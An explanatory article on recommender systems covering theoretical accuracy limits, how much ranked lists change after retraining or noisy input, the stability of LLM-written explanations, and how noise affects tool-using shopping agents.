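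The members' correlation of 0.69 was still far below what a perfect predictor would achieve. A perfect predictor's correlation with a noisy rating is the square root of the rating's reliability, as Hill and colleagues pointed out in 1995. Their reliability of 0.83 gives a limit of √0.83 = 0.91, though that figure comes from other people and other films. Some of the gap may be due to chance circumstances on the evening of the viewing, which repeated ratings don't measure, and the rest to things that neither the member nor the recommender knew in advance.

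### Entropy and the next item

Many services try to predict a person's next choice instead of a star rating. For this task, the limit is predictability, the highest accuracy any algorithm could reach on a given prediction task and dataset. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain that if the best existing algorithm is already near this limit, it is not worth much more work, even if its accuracy is low.

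Suppose that, given everything in her history, Chloe will watch film A next with probability 0.5, film B with probability 0.25 and film C with probability 0.25. The best possible algorithm recommends A and is right half the time. Real probabilities are unknown, so researchers first estimate how uncertain the choice is. The usual measure is entropy,

S = −Σ p log₂ p,

which for Chloe is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. It equals the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify her choice. One question ("Is it A?") is enough half the time, and otherwise a second one separates B from C.

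Fano's inequality converts entropy into a limit on accuracy. Let Π be the probability that the best guess is right. Learning whether it is right provides H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) bits. If it is wrong, N − 1 candidates remain, and identifying the correct one takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Therefore

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

The highest Π that satisfies this is the upper bound on accuracy. With Chloe's three films, Π = 0.5 gives 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the bound is 0.5, which is exactly right.

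Suppose the catalogue has 1,000 films, but she will still choose only A, B or C. The entropy is still 1.5 bits and the best accuracy is still 0.5, but the bound rises to about 0.90. This is because Fano's inequality must hold for every set of probabilities with that entropy, including one that gives a single film a probability of 0.90 and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the other 999. The bound is still true, but a developer who relied on it would keep trying to raise accuracy above 0.5, which is impossible here.

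*Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to a 2010 study by Song and colleagues, which put the limit for predicting people's movements at 93%. The method estimates the entropy of a user's history by finding, at each point, the shortest run of items that has not occurred before. If these runs are long, the history is repetitive and its entropy is low.

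Fano's bound also works badly for lists. Treating a list of ten films as a single guess replaces 1,000 candidates with 990, which hardly changes the bound, so the list would appear no easier than one guess. The 2023 paper instead uses the behaviour of many users to estimate how probable the second, third and later choices are relative to the first. If B and C were known to be half as likely as A each, the bound for Chloe would fall back to 0.5 even with 1,000 candidates. If she doesn't resemble the group, however, the result may no longer be an upper bound.

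### A bound from below

Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, estimate the limit without using the number of candidates. A choice among 2^S equally likely items has an entropy of S bits, and a guess among them would be right with probability 2^−S. Chloe's entropy is that of a choice among 2.83 equally likely films, which gives an accuracy of 0.35.

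The best possible accuracy is always at least 2^−S, where S is the entropy. The best accuracy equals p*, the probability of the most likely item. No item has a probability p above p*, so −log₂ p is at least −log₂ p* for every item. Averaging −log₂ p over all items, weighted by their probabilities, gives S. So S ≥ −log₂ p*, which rearranges to p* ≥ 2^−S. Chloe's true limit of 0.5 lies between this lower bound of 0.35 and Fano's upper bound.

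A lower bound guarantees that some algorithm could do at least that well, but it can't show that an algorithm has reached the limit. It may also be very loose when the catalogue is large. If film A has a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 other films share the rest equally, the entropy is 5.98 bits and the lower bound is 0.016. Fano's bound in that case is exactly 0.5, which is the correct limit.

The proof also applies to the true entropy of the next choice, which nobody can observe. Xu and colleagues replace it with sample entropy, which is a different quantity. Sample entropy is a sensible measure of regularity, based on how often sequences that match for several steps also match at the next one. If only identical items count as matches, their estimate is the share of matching runs that also agree on the next item.

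In one of their own simulations, an artificial user repeats the previous item with probability p and otherwise picks at random from a catalogue of N items, so the best possible accuracy is p + (1 − p) / N. With p = 0.5 and 10,000 items, this is about 0.5. The true entropy is about 7.6 bits, which gives a proven lower bound on that accuracy of only 0.005. Yet across a range of values of p, the estimates had an RMSE of 0.027 from the best accuracy, compared with 0.278 for estimates from Fano's inequality. The estimator worked well here because its estimates were not close to the bound that motivated it. In a second simulation, users kept returning to a favourite item that occasionally changed, and the RMSEs were 0.078 and 0.395 respectively.

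### Eleven real datasets

Nobody knows the best possible accuracy with real users, so Xu and colleagues trained 18 recommenders on 11 datasets and used the best result on each dataset as a reference. Six of the datasets show how widely these results varied.

| Dataset | What it records | Best model's Hit@1 | Best model's Hit@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOTM | Music playlists | 0% | 14.9% |
| TaFeng | Grocery purchases | 0.9% | 13.2% |
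| LastFM | Music listening | 9.3% | 25.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | Film ratings | 6.8% | 38.7% |
| Algebra | Students' exercises | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Bridge | Students' exercises | 45.5% | 68.0% |

Across 11 datasets, the rank correlation between the new method's predictability estimates and the best Hit@20 was 0.914, compared with 0.864 for the estimates from Fano's inequality. With so few datasets, a few of them changing places in the rankings could account for this difference. The new method needs no trained recommender, so it could still help predict which datasets will be difficult with little computation.

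A ranking can't show how high the ceiling is, though, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation at 0.914. The theory also concerns a single guess, while Hit@20 allows twenty. Xu and colleagues chose Hit@20 because the best Hit@1 was zero on three datasets, which left little to compare. The choice affects the order, since Bridge is ahead of Algebra on Hit@1 but behind it on Hit@20.

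The gap between estimated predictability and the best Hit@20 was larger for LastFM than for most datasets. Xu and colleagues interpret this as room for better algorithms, but the estimate could also be too high for this dataset, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### A ceiling on one score

Both kinds of limit depend on how accuracy is scored, and a better score may not mean a more useful service. RMSE counts an error on a film that nobody would recommend as heavily as one on a film at the top of the list. Chen and colleagues found that, among films in a MovieLens member's top hundred, the site's predictions put pairs of later ratings in the right order only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 70% for the members' own guesses. A service could improve this order considerably with little effect on an RMSE calculated over all films. Companies may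 care about neither figure. Al Jurdi and colleagues point out that commercial systems ultimately measure satisfaction by what people buy from the recommendations.

High predictability may reflect only habit. In the 2026 study, people who stuck to popular items were generally easier to predict than those who looked for unfamiliar ones. For a listener who plays the same album every morning, a service can reach a high Hit@1 by suggesting that album, which the listener would have played anyway.

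A low ceiling on accuracy may just mean that a person has many good options. If Chloe would be equally happy with any of ten films and picks one at random, no algorithm can predict her choice more than 10% of the time. A recommender that suggests one of the ten will usually fail to predict her choice, but she will still enjoy the film it suggests.

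## How much do recommendations change when one training record changes?

If Chloe would be equally happy with any of ten films, a retrained recommender could suggest a different one without being any less accurate. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) measures how much recommendation lists change after retraining when the training data change as little as possible.

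They trained a model and stored its ranking of all the items for every test case. Then they deleted, replaced or inserted one interaction by one user, retrained the model from the same random seed, and compared the two sets of rankings. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Reusing it gives the network the same starting parameters, so the altered record should be the only difference between the two runs. By default, their published code tests on the last 10% of each user's interactions and makes 50 training passes through the rest.

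The experiment covered four sequential recommenders. TiSASRec weights each earlier item based partly on the time between items. LSTM, LatentCross and JODIE are recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of the user and update it after each item. The four datasets recorded songs played on Last.fm, places visited on Foursquare, posts on Reddit and edits on Wikipedia.

### Two ways to compare lists

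Top-10 Jaccard similarity is the number of items that appear in both top-10 lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two lists with five items in common contain 15 different items together, so they score 5/15 = 0.33. The order of items within each list doesn't affect the score.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) does take account of order. It works out what share of items two lists have in common at each depth d, meaning among their first d places, and adds up these shares with weights that shrink further down:

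RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (items in common among the first d) / d

The setting p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. The recommended value is 0.9. Here are two invented rankings of the four films from Dev's table.

| Depth | Before | After | Share in common | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shrek | Memento | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Memento | Shrek | 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | The Dark Knight Rises | The Triplets of Belleville | 2/3 | 0.081 |
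| 4 | The Triplets of Belleville | The Dark Knight Rises | 1 | 0.0729 |

The total is 0.217. Two identical lists of four would score only 0.344, because the weights add up to 1 only if the list is infinitely long. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (Betello, Siciliano and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by dividing the score by the highest possible score, which gives 0.63 here. The correction matters for short lists but is negligible for rankings of thousands of items.

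Rank list sensitivity is the average of either measure over all test cases. Despite the name, a high value means that the lists are stable.

### What one deletion did

On Foursquare, deleting one random record left an average RBO of 0.78 to 0.93, depending on the model. Oh and colleagues then looked for a record whose deletion would change the recommendations more. Their method, CASPER, draws a graph with arrows from each interaction to the later ones it can influence. For example, Ana's first play of a song might lead to her next play and to the next play of that song by somebody else. For each interaction, CASPER counts how many others can be reached by following the arrows, then picks the interaction with the highest count. Deleting that record lowered the RBO of the most stable model to 0.67.

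Average accuracy barely changed. Each case in a next-item test has one correct answer, so the other nine items in a top-ten list can all change without affecting the score. One user's list may also gain its correct item while another's loses its own, which leaves the average unchanged.

Recommendations changed most for users whose recommendations were already poor. The experiment doesn't establish why, but the model may have little information about these users, which leaves more near-ties in their rankings.

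### What does an overlap of 0.78 mean?

Dragnev points out in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings* that RBO has no built-in reference value, which makes a score hard to interpret. Oh and colleagues state that two random rankings would score about 0.5, but this doesn't match their formula at the recommended setting.

Two random rankings of N items share, on average, d²/N of their top d items, a proportion of d/N. With p = 0.9, the weighted average depth is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the expected score is 10/N, or about 0.002 for the 5,597 places in the Foursquare data. Weighting every depth equally would give a score of 0.5, because d/N averages one half over the whole ranking.

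The first ten places determine 86% of the score at p = 0.9, but about 1% if every depth counts equally. With equal weighting, nearly all the rest of the score comes from items ranked too low for any user to see.

The options listed with the published code don't include p, but results from a follow-up paper help to settle the matter. *FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula and reports both measures. In one test of the LSTM model on Foursquare, the average top-10 Jaccard similarity was 0.114, or about two shared items in ten, while the average RBO was 0.646. At p = 0.9, lists with so few shared items could score at most about 0.66, and only if nearly every user's shared items held the top places in both lists and the lists became identical almost immediately below tenth place. Betello and colleagues found a similarly low Jaccard score of 0.083 in one of their own tests,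 on top-20 lists, and their corrected RBO was 0.110.

Equal weighting, or something close to it, is therefore the likelier explanation. On a scale where random rankings score 0.5, an RBO of 0.78 is a little over halfway from random to identical, 0.93 is 86% of the way, and 0.67 is about a third of the way. These are still large changes for one record, but they describe the whole catalogue, not the part people look at.

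The top-10 figures in *FINEST* are more informative, although those tests deleted a random 0.1% of the training records rather than a single record. This was about 170 records on Foursquare and 1,160 on Last.fm. Across three models, the average similarity was 0.17 to 0.35, so a typical user kept about three to five of their ten recommendations.

### How a small difference spreads

Oh and colleagues give two causes. One is that differences accumulate during training. A network learns through thousands of small updates, each calculated from the parameters that the previous one left. Deleting a record changes one update slightly, so the next starts from slightly different parameters, and the difference between the two runs can grow.

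Not every model behaves like this. In matrix factorisation, if the film numbers stay fixed, the formula for Dev's numbers has a single solution, so two training runs that start in different places will both reach it. A deep network has many solutions that fit the data about equally well. *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) tested this on very simple models with artificial data. Rounding errors alone made deep models' predictions differ noticeably, even when the models started with identical parameters and were trained on the examples in the same order. The same errors had a negligible effect on models with a single best solution. Models of the same kind were all equally accurate.

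The other cause is the training goal, which specifies only the top item. Suppose a user's next film was *Memento* and the model gave it a probability of 0.5. The penalty for that example is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 however the model divides the remaining 0.5 among the other films, so the example contains no information about which film should come second. Other users with similar histories chose other films, so the data contain some information about the rest of the order, but much less than about first place.

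### Compared with a new seed

If training amplifies any small difference, deleting a record may change recommendations mainly because it disturbs training, and hardly at all because of what the record contained. One way to check is to retrain on the same data and change only the random seed.

Betello and colleagues did this with two sequential recommenders, the attention-based SASRec and the recurrent network GRU4Rec, training each twice on four datasets. The table shows their average Jaccard similarities as approximate numbers of shared items.

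| Dataset | SASRec: change in Recall@20 | SASRec: items shared out of 20 | GRU4Rec: change in Recall@20 | GRU4Rec: items shared out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.5% | 13 | 1.7% | 12 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.4% | 15 | 0.2% | 10 |
| Foursquare, New York | 0.9% | 9 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Foursquare, Tokyo | 1.4% | 8 | 0.8% | 6 |

The most striking result is in the New York row, where two versions of GRU4Rec whose recall differed by a thousandth agreed on only three suggestions in twenty. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so another pair might give a somewhat different number.

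Betello and colleagues list 32 differences in accuracy, 9 of which are above 1%, although they call the differences negligible and almost always under 1%. The largest is 4.7%, for GRU4Rec's mean reciprocal rank on the Tokyo data. This score averages 1 divided by the position of the correct item, so it is more sensitive than recall to where the item appears in the list.

They also kept the seed fixed and removed ten records from every user's history. When they removed the ten earliest records, GRU4Rec's lists for New York shared just under three items in twenty with the originals, hardly fewer than when only the seed changed. SASRec's lists for MovieLens-1M shared eleven, compared with fifteen for a new seed, so the missing data itself had an effect there. When they removed the ten most recent records instead, SASRec's lists shared only four items, and its NDCG fell by 56%.

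Oh and colleagues had reported the opposite pattern in 2022, with early records mattering more. The two experiments test different changes to the data. One early record can influence many later steps of training, and CASPER uses this to find its targets. Removing every user's last ten records leaves the model without their latest behaviour, which is probably the best guide to what they will do next.

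If the content of a record is what matters, deleting influential records should change recommendations more than deleting random ones. These are the average top-10 Jaccard similarities in *FINEST* after each kind of deletion.

| Dataset and model | Random records | Records chosen by CASPER |
|---|---|---|
| Last.fm, TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.200 |
| Last.fm, BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Last.fm, LSTM | 0.269 | 0.172 |
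| Foursquare, TiSASRec | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| Foursquare, BERT4Rec | 0.354 | 0.357 |
| Foursquare, LSTM | 0.168 | 0.114 |

In three of the six cases, the choice of records made practically no difference, and most of the change probably came from the training process. In the other three, the choice clearly mattered.

Using the same seed doesn't rule out this explanation for the one-record experiment. If a program shuffles its training data, the same seed produces a different order for 99,999 records than for 100,000, so deleting one record can rearrange all the others. Hardware adds some variation too. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes earlier work that fixed the seed and several other sources of randomness, and reproduced its results exactly on one machine but not on another. The cleanest comparison would retrain the model with nothing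 deleted, once with the old seed and once with a new one, and measure how much more the recommendation lists change after a deletion.

### Later evidence on repeated runs

*From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) measured variation between runs in another setting, software that recommends molecules likely to bind to a given protein, or proteins for a given molecule. When only the seed changed, two models' top tens shared an average of 2.2 molecules or 1.9 proteins, from a catalogue of 468 molecules and 469 proteins. Random lists would share about 0.2. On a separate set with known answers, no seed was clearly better than the others at finding real matches. A laboratory that tested the top ten from one run would therefore spend most of its budget on candidates that another run would have left out, with no reason to prefer either list.

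Accuracy isn't always this steady. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) trained recommenders on MovieLens-1M with seven seeds. For TIGER, which generates a code for the next item piece by piece, Recall@10 ranged from 0.284 to 0.305. The paper's own model, CQG-Single, beat TIGER with every seed, but its lead ranged from 0.6% to 10.7%, so a researcher who used only one seed could have reported either figure.

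Recommenders built on large language models can give different answers without any retraining. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) cites measurements in which a model received the same request for product recommendations more than once in a day. The sets of brands it returned had a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 to 0.61, which means that lists of equal length shared between two thirds and three quarters of their brands. Switching to a different provider's model lowered the similarity to 0.35.

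### Click predictions that don't repeat

The same problem occurs in deployed systems. In *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, Shamir and Lin (2022) of Google write that a system may not give the same recommendations twice, even for the same user and the same request. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), about Google's advertising models, measures this by the relative prediction difference, the gap between the predictions of two models built the same way, divided by their average. If one model gives an advertisement a 0.9% chance of a click and the other gives it 1.1%, the difference is 0.2/1.0 = 20%. Differences between deep models could be that large, but the usual accuracy measures didn't reveal them, and they could become apparent only after a model was deployed.

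Shamir and Lin trace much of the variation to a standard component of neural networks, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Suppose rounding errors give a unit an input of −0.001 in one training run and +0.001 in another. The slope is 0 in the first run and 1 in the second, so the unit learns from that example only in the second run.

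SmeLU, their replacement for ReLU, has a curve in place of the corner. Between −β and β it outputs (x + β)²/(4β), and outside that range it is the same as ReLU. With β = 1, the slopes at −0.001 and +0.001 are 0.4995 and 0.5005, so the two runs learn almost the same thing. *On the Factory Floor* reports that smooth functions like this made predictions more reproducible and slightly more accurate. *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* (2020) had already found smaller prediction differences at equal or better accuracy.

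Another remedy is to train several copies of the model from different starting points and average their predictions. If the copies vary independently, the averages of two groups of four typically differ half as much as the predictions of two single copies, but each group takes four times the computation to train. Shamir and Lin add that most remedies other than smooth functions reduce accuracy somewhat.

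### Making rankings steadier

Averaging also helped in earlier work on rating predictions. According to *Predictive accuracy of recommender algorithms* (2024), Adomavicius and Zhang introduced stability as a measure of recommender performance in 2010 and later tested two general methods of improving it. Bagging trains a model on many random resamples of the data and averages the results. Iterative smoothing feeds a model's predictions back into its training data until they are consistent with one another. Both methods produced more stable predictions than the original algorithms. Stability also depended on how many ratings were missing, the number and distribution of new ratings, and how the algorithm adjusted for users who rate high or low.

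Neither method aims directly at the order of a list. *FINEST* does, by starting from a trained recommender and saving its rankings as a reference. It then continues the training for 50 more passes. In each pass it deletes, replaces or inserts a fresh random 1% of the interactions, and penalises the model when its rankings depart from the saved ones. For each pair of neighbours in the reference list, the penalty is

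max(score of the lower item − score of the higher item + 0.1, 0).

If the higher item scores 2.00 and the lower one 1.95, the penalty is 0.05, even though they are in the right order. The penalty disappears only when the gap reaches 0.1, so the method widens the gap between items with nearly equal scores. A similar penalty keeps items from further down the list out of the top places.

The next table shows roughly how many of a user's top ten recommendations remained in the top ten after the random deletion of 0.1% of the training records, calculated from the average Jaccard similarities.

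| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | With FINEST |
|---|---|---|
| Last.fm, TiSASRec | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Last.fm, BERT4Rec | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Last.fm, LSTM | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Foursquare, TiSASRec | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Foursquare, BERT4Rec | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Foursquare, LSTM | 2.9 | 5.8 |

The method didn't reduce accuracy, and on Last.fm it slightly raised Recall@10 for all three models, for example from 0.318 to 0.343 for BERT4Rec. The gains in accuracy and stability seem to come from different parts of the method. In a separate test of BERT4Rec with the CASPER deletions, extra training on randomly altered data without the ranking penalty achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain in recall, but only a third of its gain in top-10 similarity. The ranking penalty without the altered data achieved about three quarters of the gain in similarity.

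These tests count any change in a list as a fault. That is reasonable when the change comes from random deletions, but a service also retrains its model to learn about new items and tastes, and a model whose rankings change little may be slower to do so. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) proposes measuring both stability and plasticity, which is the ability to adapt to new data. In preliminary results on Goodreads book data, a method that looks for similar users, like the one that matched Dev with Chloe, was more stable but adapted less than two models that learn lists of numbers for users and items.

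Adomavicius and Zhang found the reverse in 2010, when learned models were more stable than methods that compare users directly. But the two studies measure stability differently. The 2010 study tracks how much individual predictions change when new ratings arrive. The Goodreads study uses an accuracy score, so a model could count as perfectly stable even if it changed every reader's list of books.

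## What do stray clicks and badly worded requests do at the moment of use?

A sequential recommender reads the user's latest history each time it makes a list, so a song the nephew plays on Sunday night can change his aunt's recommendations on Monday without any retraining. *A Survey on Robust Sequential Recommendation* (2026) explains that noise is harder to handle at this point because the user's next choice hasn't happened yet. During training, a model can compare each past item with what the user chose next.

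The survey cites studies in which 4.7% to 6.3% of clicks were accidental, with a higher share on phones than on computers. If 5% of clicks are accidental and these occur independently, a history of 10 clicks has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a history of 50 has a 92% chance. However, each click in a longer history usually has less influence on the recommendations.

### How much one click weighs

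Suppose a model gives jazz songs the number +1 and children's songs −1, and describes a listener by the average across the songs they've played. One children's song among 5 plays lowers the average from 1 to 0.6, while one among 50 lowers it only to 0.96.

Most sequential models don't weight all items equally. If each play counts twice as much as the one before it, the latest play has about half the total weight, however long the history is. If that play is a children's song, the average falls from 1 to about 0. After five more jazz songs, the children's song has a weight of 1/64 and the average is back to 0.97. A stray click therefore distorts the average more than it would with equal weights, but the effect fades within a few plays.

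Attention-based models such as SASRec learn how much weight to give each item in a user's history. The model gives each item a relevance score s, and the item's weight is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over the whole history. If a stray item scores 2 and all the others score 0, its weight is 45% in a history of 10 items and 13% in a history of 50. SASRec computes the scores by comparing each item with the latest one, so a stray click in last place also changes the weights of all the earlier items.

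Attention models can weigh the items in a user's history through several parallel calculations, called heads. For *Disagreement as Signals* (2026), researchers added an item that a language model had picked to suit a user's history, then dropped the oldest item to keep the length the same. Even a plausible addition could disproportionately change the weights in a few heads and distort the prediction. *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training* (2023) also describes sequential models as especially vulnerable to changes at the end of a history.

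### Adding and removing items

*A Self-Correcting Sequential Recommender* (2023) tested trained models on altered histories. Each item had a 10% chance of deletion and a 10% chance of having a random item inserted before it. The histories averaged 8 to 10 items, so a typical history lost about one item and gained about one. *Quality-Aware Collaborative Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) used the same three datasets but raised both chances to 30%. The table shows SASRec's Hit@10 before and after each change.

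| Dataset | 10% deleted, 10% inserted | 30% deleted, 30% inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 45.6% → 45.3% | 46.4% → 43.7% |
| Amazon sports products | 46.2% → 45.2% | 46.0% → 42.8% |
| Yelp | 78.0% → 77.1% | 78.3% → 73.3% |

Even the heavier noise reduced SASRec's hits by only 6% to 7%. But the test was easy, because the model had to rank the correct item against just 99 random ones, most of which probably had little to do with the user's tastes. Choosing from a whole catalogue requires much finer distinctions. *Intent-Guided Reasoning for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) reports that disturbing 20% of interactions lowered SASRec's Recall@10 by 18.6% on one dataset and 12.2% on another, from baselines of only 7.1% and 5.2%. Some of that drop may come from noise in training.

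Other experiments added only random items. *RaSeRec* (2024) reports significantly lower accuracy after adding 10% to 30% random items to the test histories. *Intent-aware Diffusion with Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) found that its own model's accuracy fell faster once the added items exceeded 15%. All the models it compared were less accurate for people with short histories, even without added noise.

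Test-time augmentation can improve predictions by making altered copies of a user's history and combining the predictions from each, which reduces the influence of any single item. In *Data Augmentation as Free Lunch* (2025), hiding items or replacing them with similar ones worked best. Adding random noise also helped SASRec significantly, but made almost no difference to the recurrent model GRU4Rec.

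### Changing the order

In *Does It Look Sequential?*, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) trained models on 15 datasets and then shuffled only the test histories. These are some of their results for SASRec, with the average Jaccard similarities converted to approximate numbers of shared items.

| Dataset | Average history | Change in Hit@10 | Items shared out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30Music | 517 plays | −90% | 2 |
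| MovieLens-20M | 144 ratings | −59% | 2 |
| Amazon beauty products | 9 reviews | −39% | 4 |
| Steam games | 12 reviews | −10% | 7 |
| Yelp | 14 reviews | −2% | 5 |

Shuffling is much more drastic than a misclick. In a history of ten different items, the latest one has only a one in ten chance of staying last after a shuffle. A large loss of accuracy may reflect useful information in the original order rather than a fault in the model. For example, people often play the tracks of an album in sequence, so the last track is a good clue to the next.

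Shuffling the histories on Yelp barely reduced accuracy, so their order held almost no useful information, yet about half of each recommendation list changed. On Foursquare, GRU4Rec gave exactly the same recommendations after shuffling as before, but its Hit@10 was 10.8%, compared with 35.3% for SASRec. GRU4Rec had probably learned to recommend much the same popular places whatever the history contained.

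### Histories as text

A recommender built on a language model reads a user's history as text, such as a list of film titles followed by an instruction to rank some candidates. Language models can treat the same words differently depending on where they appear, which is another form of position bias. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) shuffled the histories of people who reviewed video games. Average NDCG@10 stayed about the same for its language-model recommender, SASRec and BERT4Rec, but the language-model recommender's scores varied much more than those of the other two. The original order didn't always give the best result.

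*Lost in Sequence* (2025) compared language-model recommenders trained on shuffled and unshuffled histories and found little difference in accuracy when both were tested on unshuffled histories. These models seem to make little use of the order of people's choices, even though rearranging a history can change their recommendations.

Missing history or product information can also change both the ranking and the model's estimate of how uncertain it is, according to *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026).

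### Which answers should change?

If Dev asks for "a funy film for tonight", the misspelling should not change the answer, but adding that he is watching with a four-year-old should. A fair test needs both kinds of change, because an assistant that recommended the same film to everyone would get full marks on misspellings and paraphrases alone.

The test also needs a baseline, because a language model can recommend different brands when it receives an identical request twice on the same day. If rewording the request changes the list no more than repeating it does, the new wording may have had no effect.

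A single unusual click is harder to judge, because it may be an accident or the start of a new interest. The survey's standard is that a recommendation list should cover all the motives suggested by the user's history without letting noise skew it. After one cartoon song, the aunt might reasonably get one cartoon song among ten suggestions, but not eight.

### Explanations that change

Some services use language models to explain why they recommend something. *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these explanations change when the customer's history changes but the recommended product stays the same. The researchers invented a shop with 200 products and 100 customers, and disturbed the histories of 20 customers in five ways, at five levels of severity. The scores are averages over four models, and a score of 1 would mean identical explanations.

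| Disturbance | What changes in the history | Score at mildest level | Score at most severe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | One to five random products added | 0.538 | 0.526 |
| Temporal shuffle | A fifth to all of the interactions reordered | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| Behaviour dilution | One to five products added from categories the customer rarely uses | 0.531 | 0.522 |
| Category drift | Up to half the products replaced with ones from other categories | 0.541 | 0.528 |
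| Missing values | Up to about half the ratings, dates and categories removed | 0.527 | 0.523 |

The score is a weighted average of four comparisons, covering words, keywords, phrasing and length. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison of words "semantic similarity" and give it the most weight, but it counts only shared words. "You like jazz" and "You dislike jazz" share two words out of three and score 0.67, while "You enjoy comedies" and "Funny films suit you" score 0.29.

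Larger models had slightly higher overall scores. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B both scored 0.492, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.519 and Llama 3.1-70B scored 0.532 (the number before "B" is billions of parameters). All four models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. Meta, which makes Llama, released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

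Adding five random products had barely more effect than adding one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on broad patterns in a history and not on individual items. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so two explanations based on the same history can also differ. The experiment did not compare explanations generated repeatedly from the same history, so much of the gap between 0.5 and 1 may have nothing to do with the disturbances. The larger models may simply vary their wording less.

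The examples give clearer evidence that noise can affect the content of an explanation. One customer bought mostly beauty products, and the model explained a skincare recommendation by citing those purchases. After the researchers added some sports products, the explanation also mentioned the customer's "active lifestyle preferences". That reason would have been false if the sports products were gifts, but a sensible update if the customer had taken up running. Zhang and colleagues note that responding to real changes in preference is desirable.

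### Unclear requests and faulty tools

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a search engine or a shop's ordering system. It can go wrong when the request is unclear or a tool returns bad information. In *AgentNoiseBench*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, on customer service, deliveries, in-store services and searches.

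User noise consisted of vague instructions, contradictory instructions, irrelevant details, changes of topic, and questions that tested the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise consisted of failed calls and of results that were incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant text. Noise lowered success rates by 20.8% on average. The table shows success rates on the customer service tasks for four models that used extended reasoning.

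| Model | No added noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 55% | 37% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that tool noise does more harm because a model can often work out what a badly phrased request means, but can't work out a price or delivery date that a tool failed to supply. GPT-5.2, however, scored 45% with either kind of noise on the delivery and in-store tasks combined, down from 53%.

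By the same reasoning, a simple misspelling should do little harm, but the benchmark has no separate category for typing errors or for paraphrases that keep the meaning. Vague instructions lowered GPT-5.2's success from 65% to 48% on in-store tasks, nearly as much as contradictory instructions did, but did no measurable harm on deliveries. Small differences are unreliable, since GPT-5.2 scored 51% on deliveries without noise in the user-noise comparison and 62% in the tool-noise comparison.

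Extended reasoning didn't reliably protect models from noise. Some models treated the noise as an important clue and built a convincing but wrong argument around it. Most models were also more vulnerable to noise in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents act cautiously at first and have few choices left at the end, but in the middle they act more confidently on what they have read.

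The researchers took the types of noise from logs of real use, but then tuned the noise to hurt the performance of one strong model, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. The 20.8% is therefore not an estimate of everyday losses. Newer models have also replaced all four in the table, so current agents may do better.

### When the assistant can buy things

OpenAI's Dots are agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026, after limiting them to a $100 plan. OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, are newer than any in *AgentNoiseBench*.

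Suppose an assistant misreads one request in a hundred. If it only suggests films, the person ignores the bad suggestion. If it orders goods at $40 each, a hundred orders will include on average one unwanted purchase, and the person either loses $40 or has to return the item, because nobody compared the alternatives before the order was placed. Swapping two products that are almost equally suitable is still harmless, so the costly errors are those that rank an unsuitable product first.

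Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If finding a product, checking its price, choosing a size and entering the address each independently succeed 98% of the time, the whole order succeeds only 92% of the time.

An assistant should ask for confirmation if the probability of an error times its cost is greater than the cost of the interruption. At a 1% error rate, the expected loss is 40 cents on a $40 order and 2 cents on a $2 order. If an interruption costs the user 10 cents' worth of time, the assistant should ask about the $40 order but not the $2 one.

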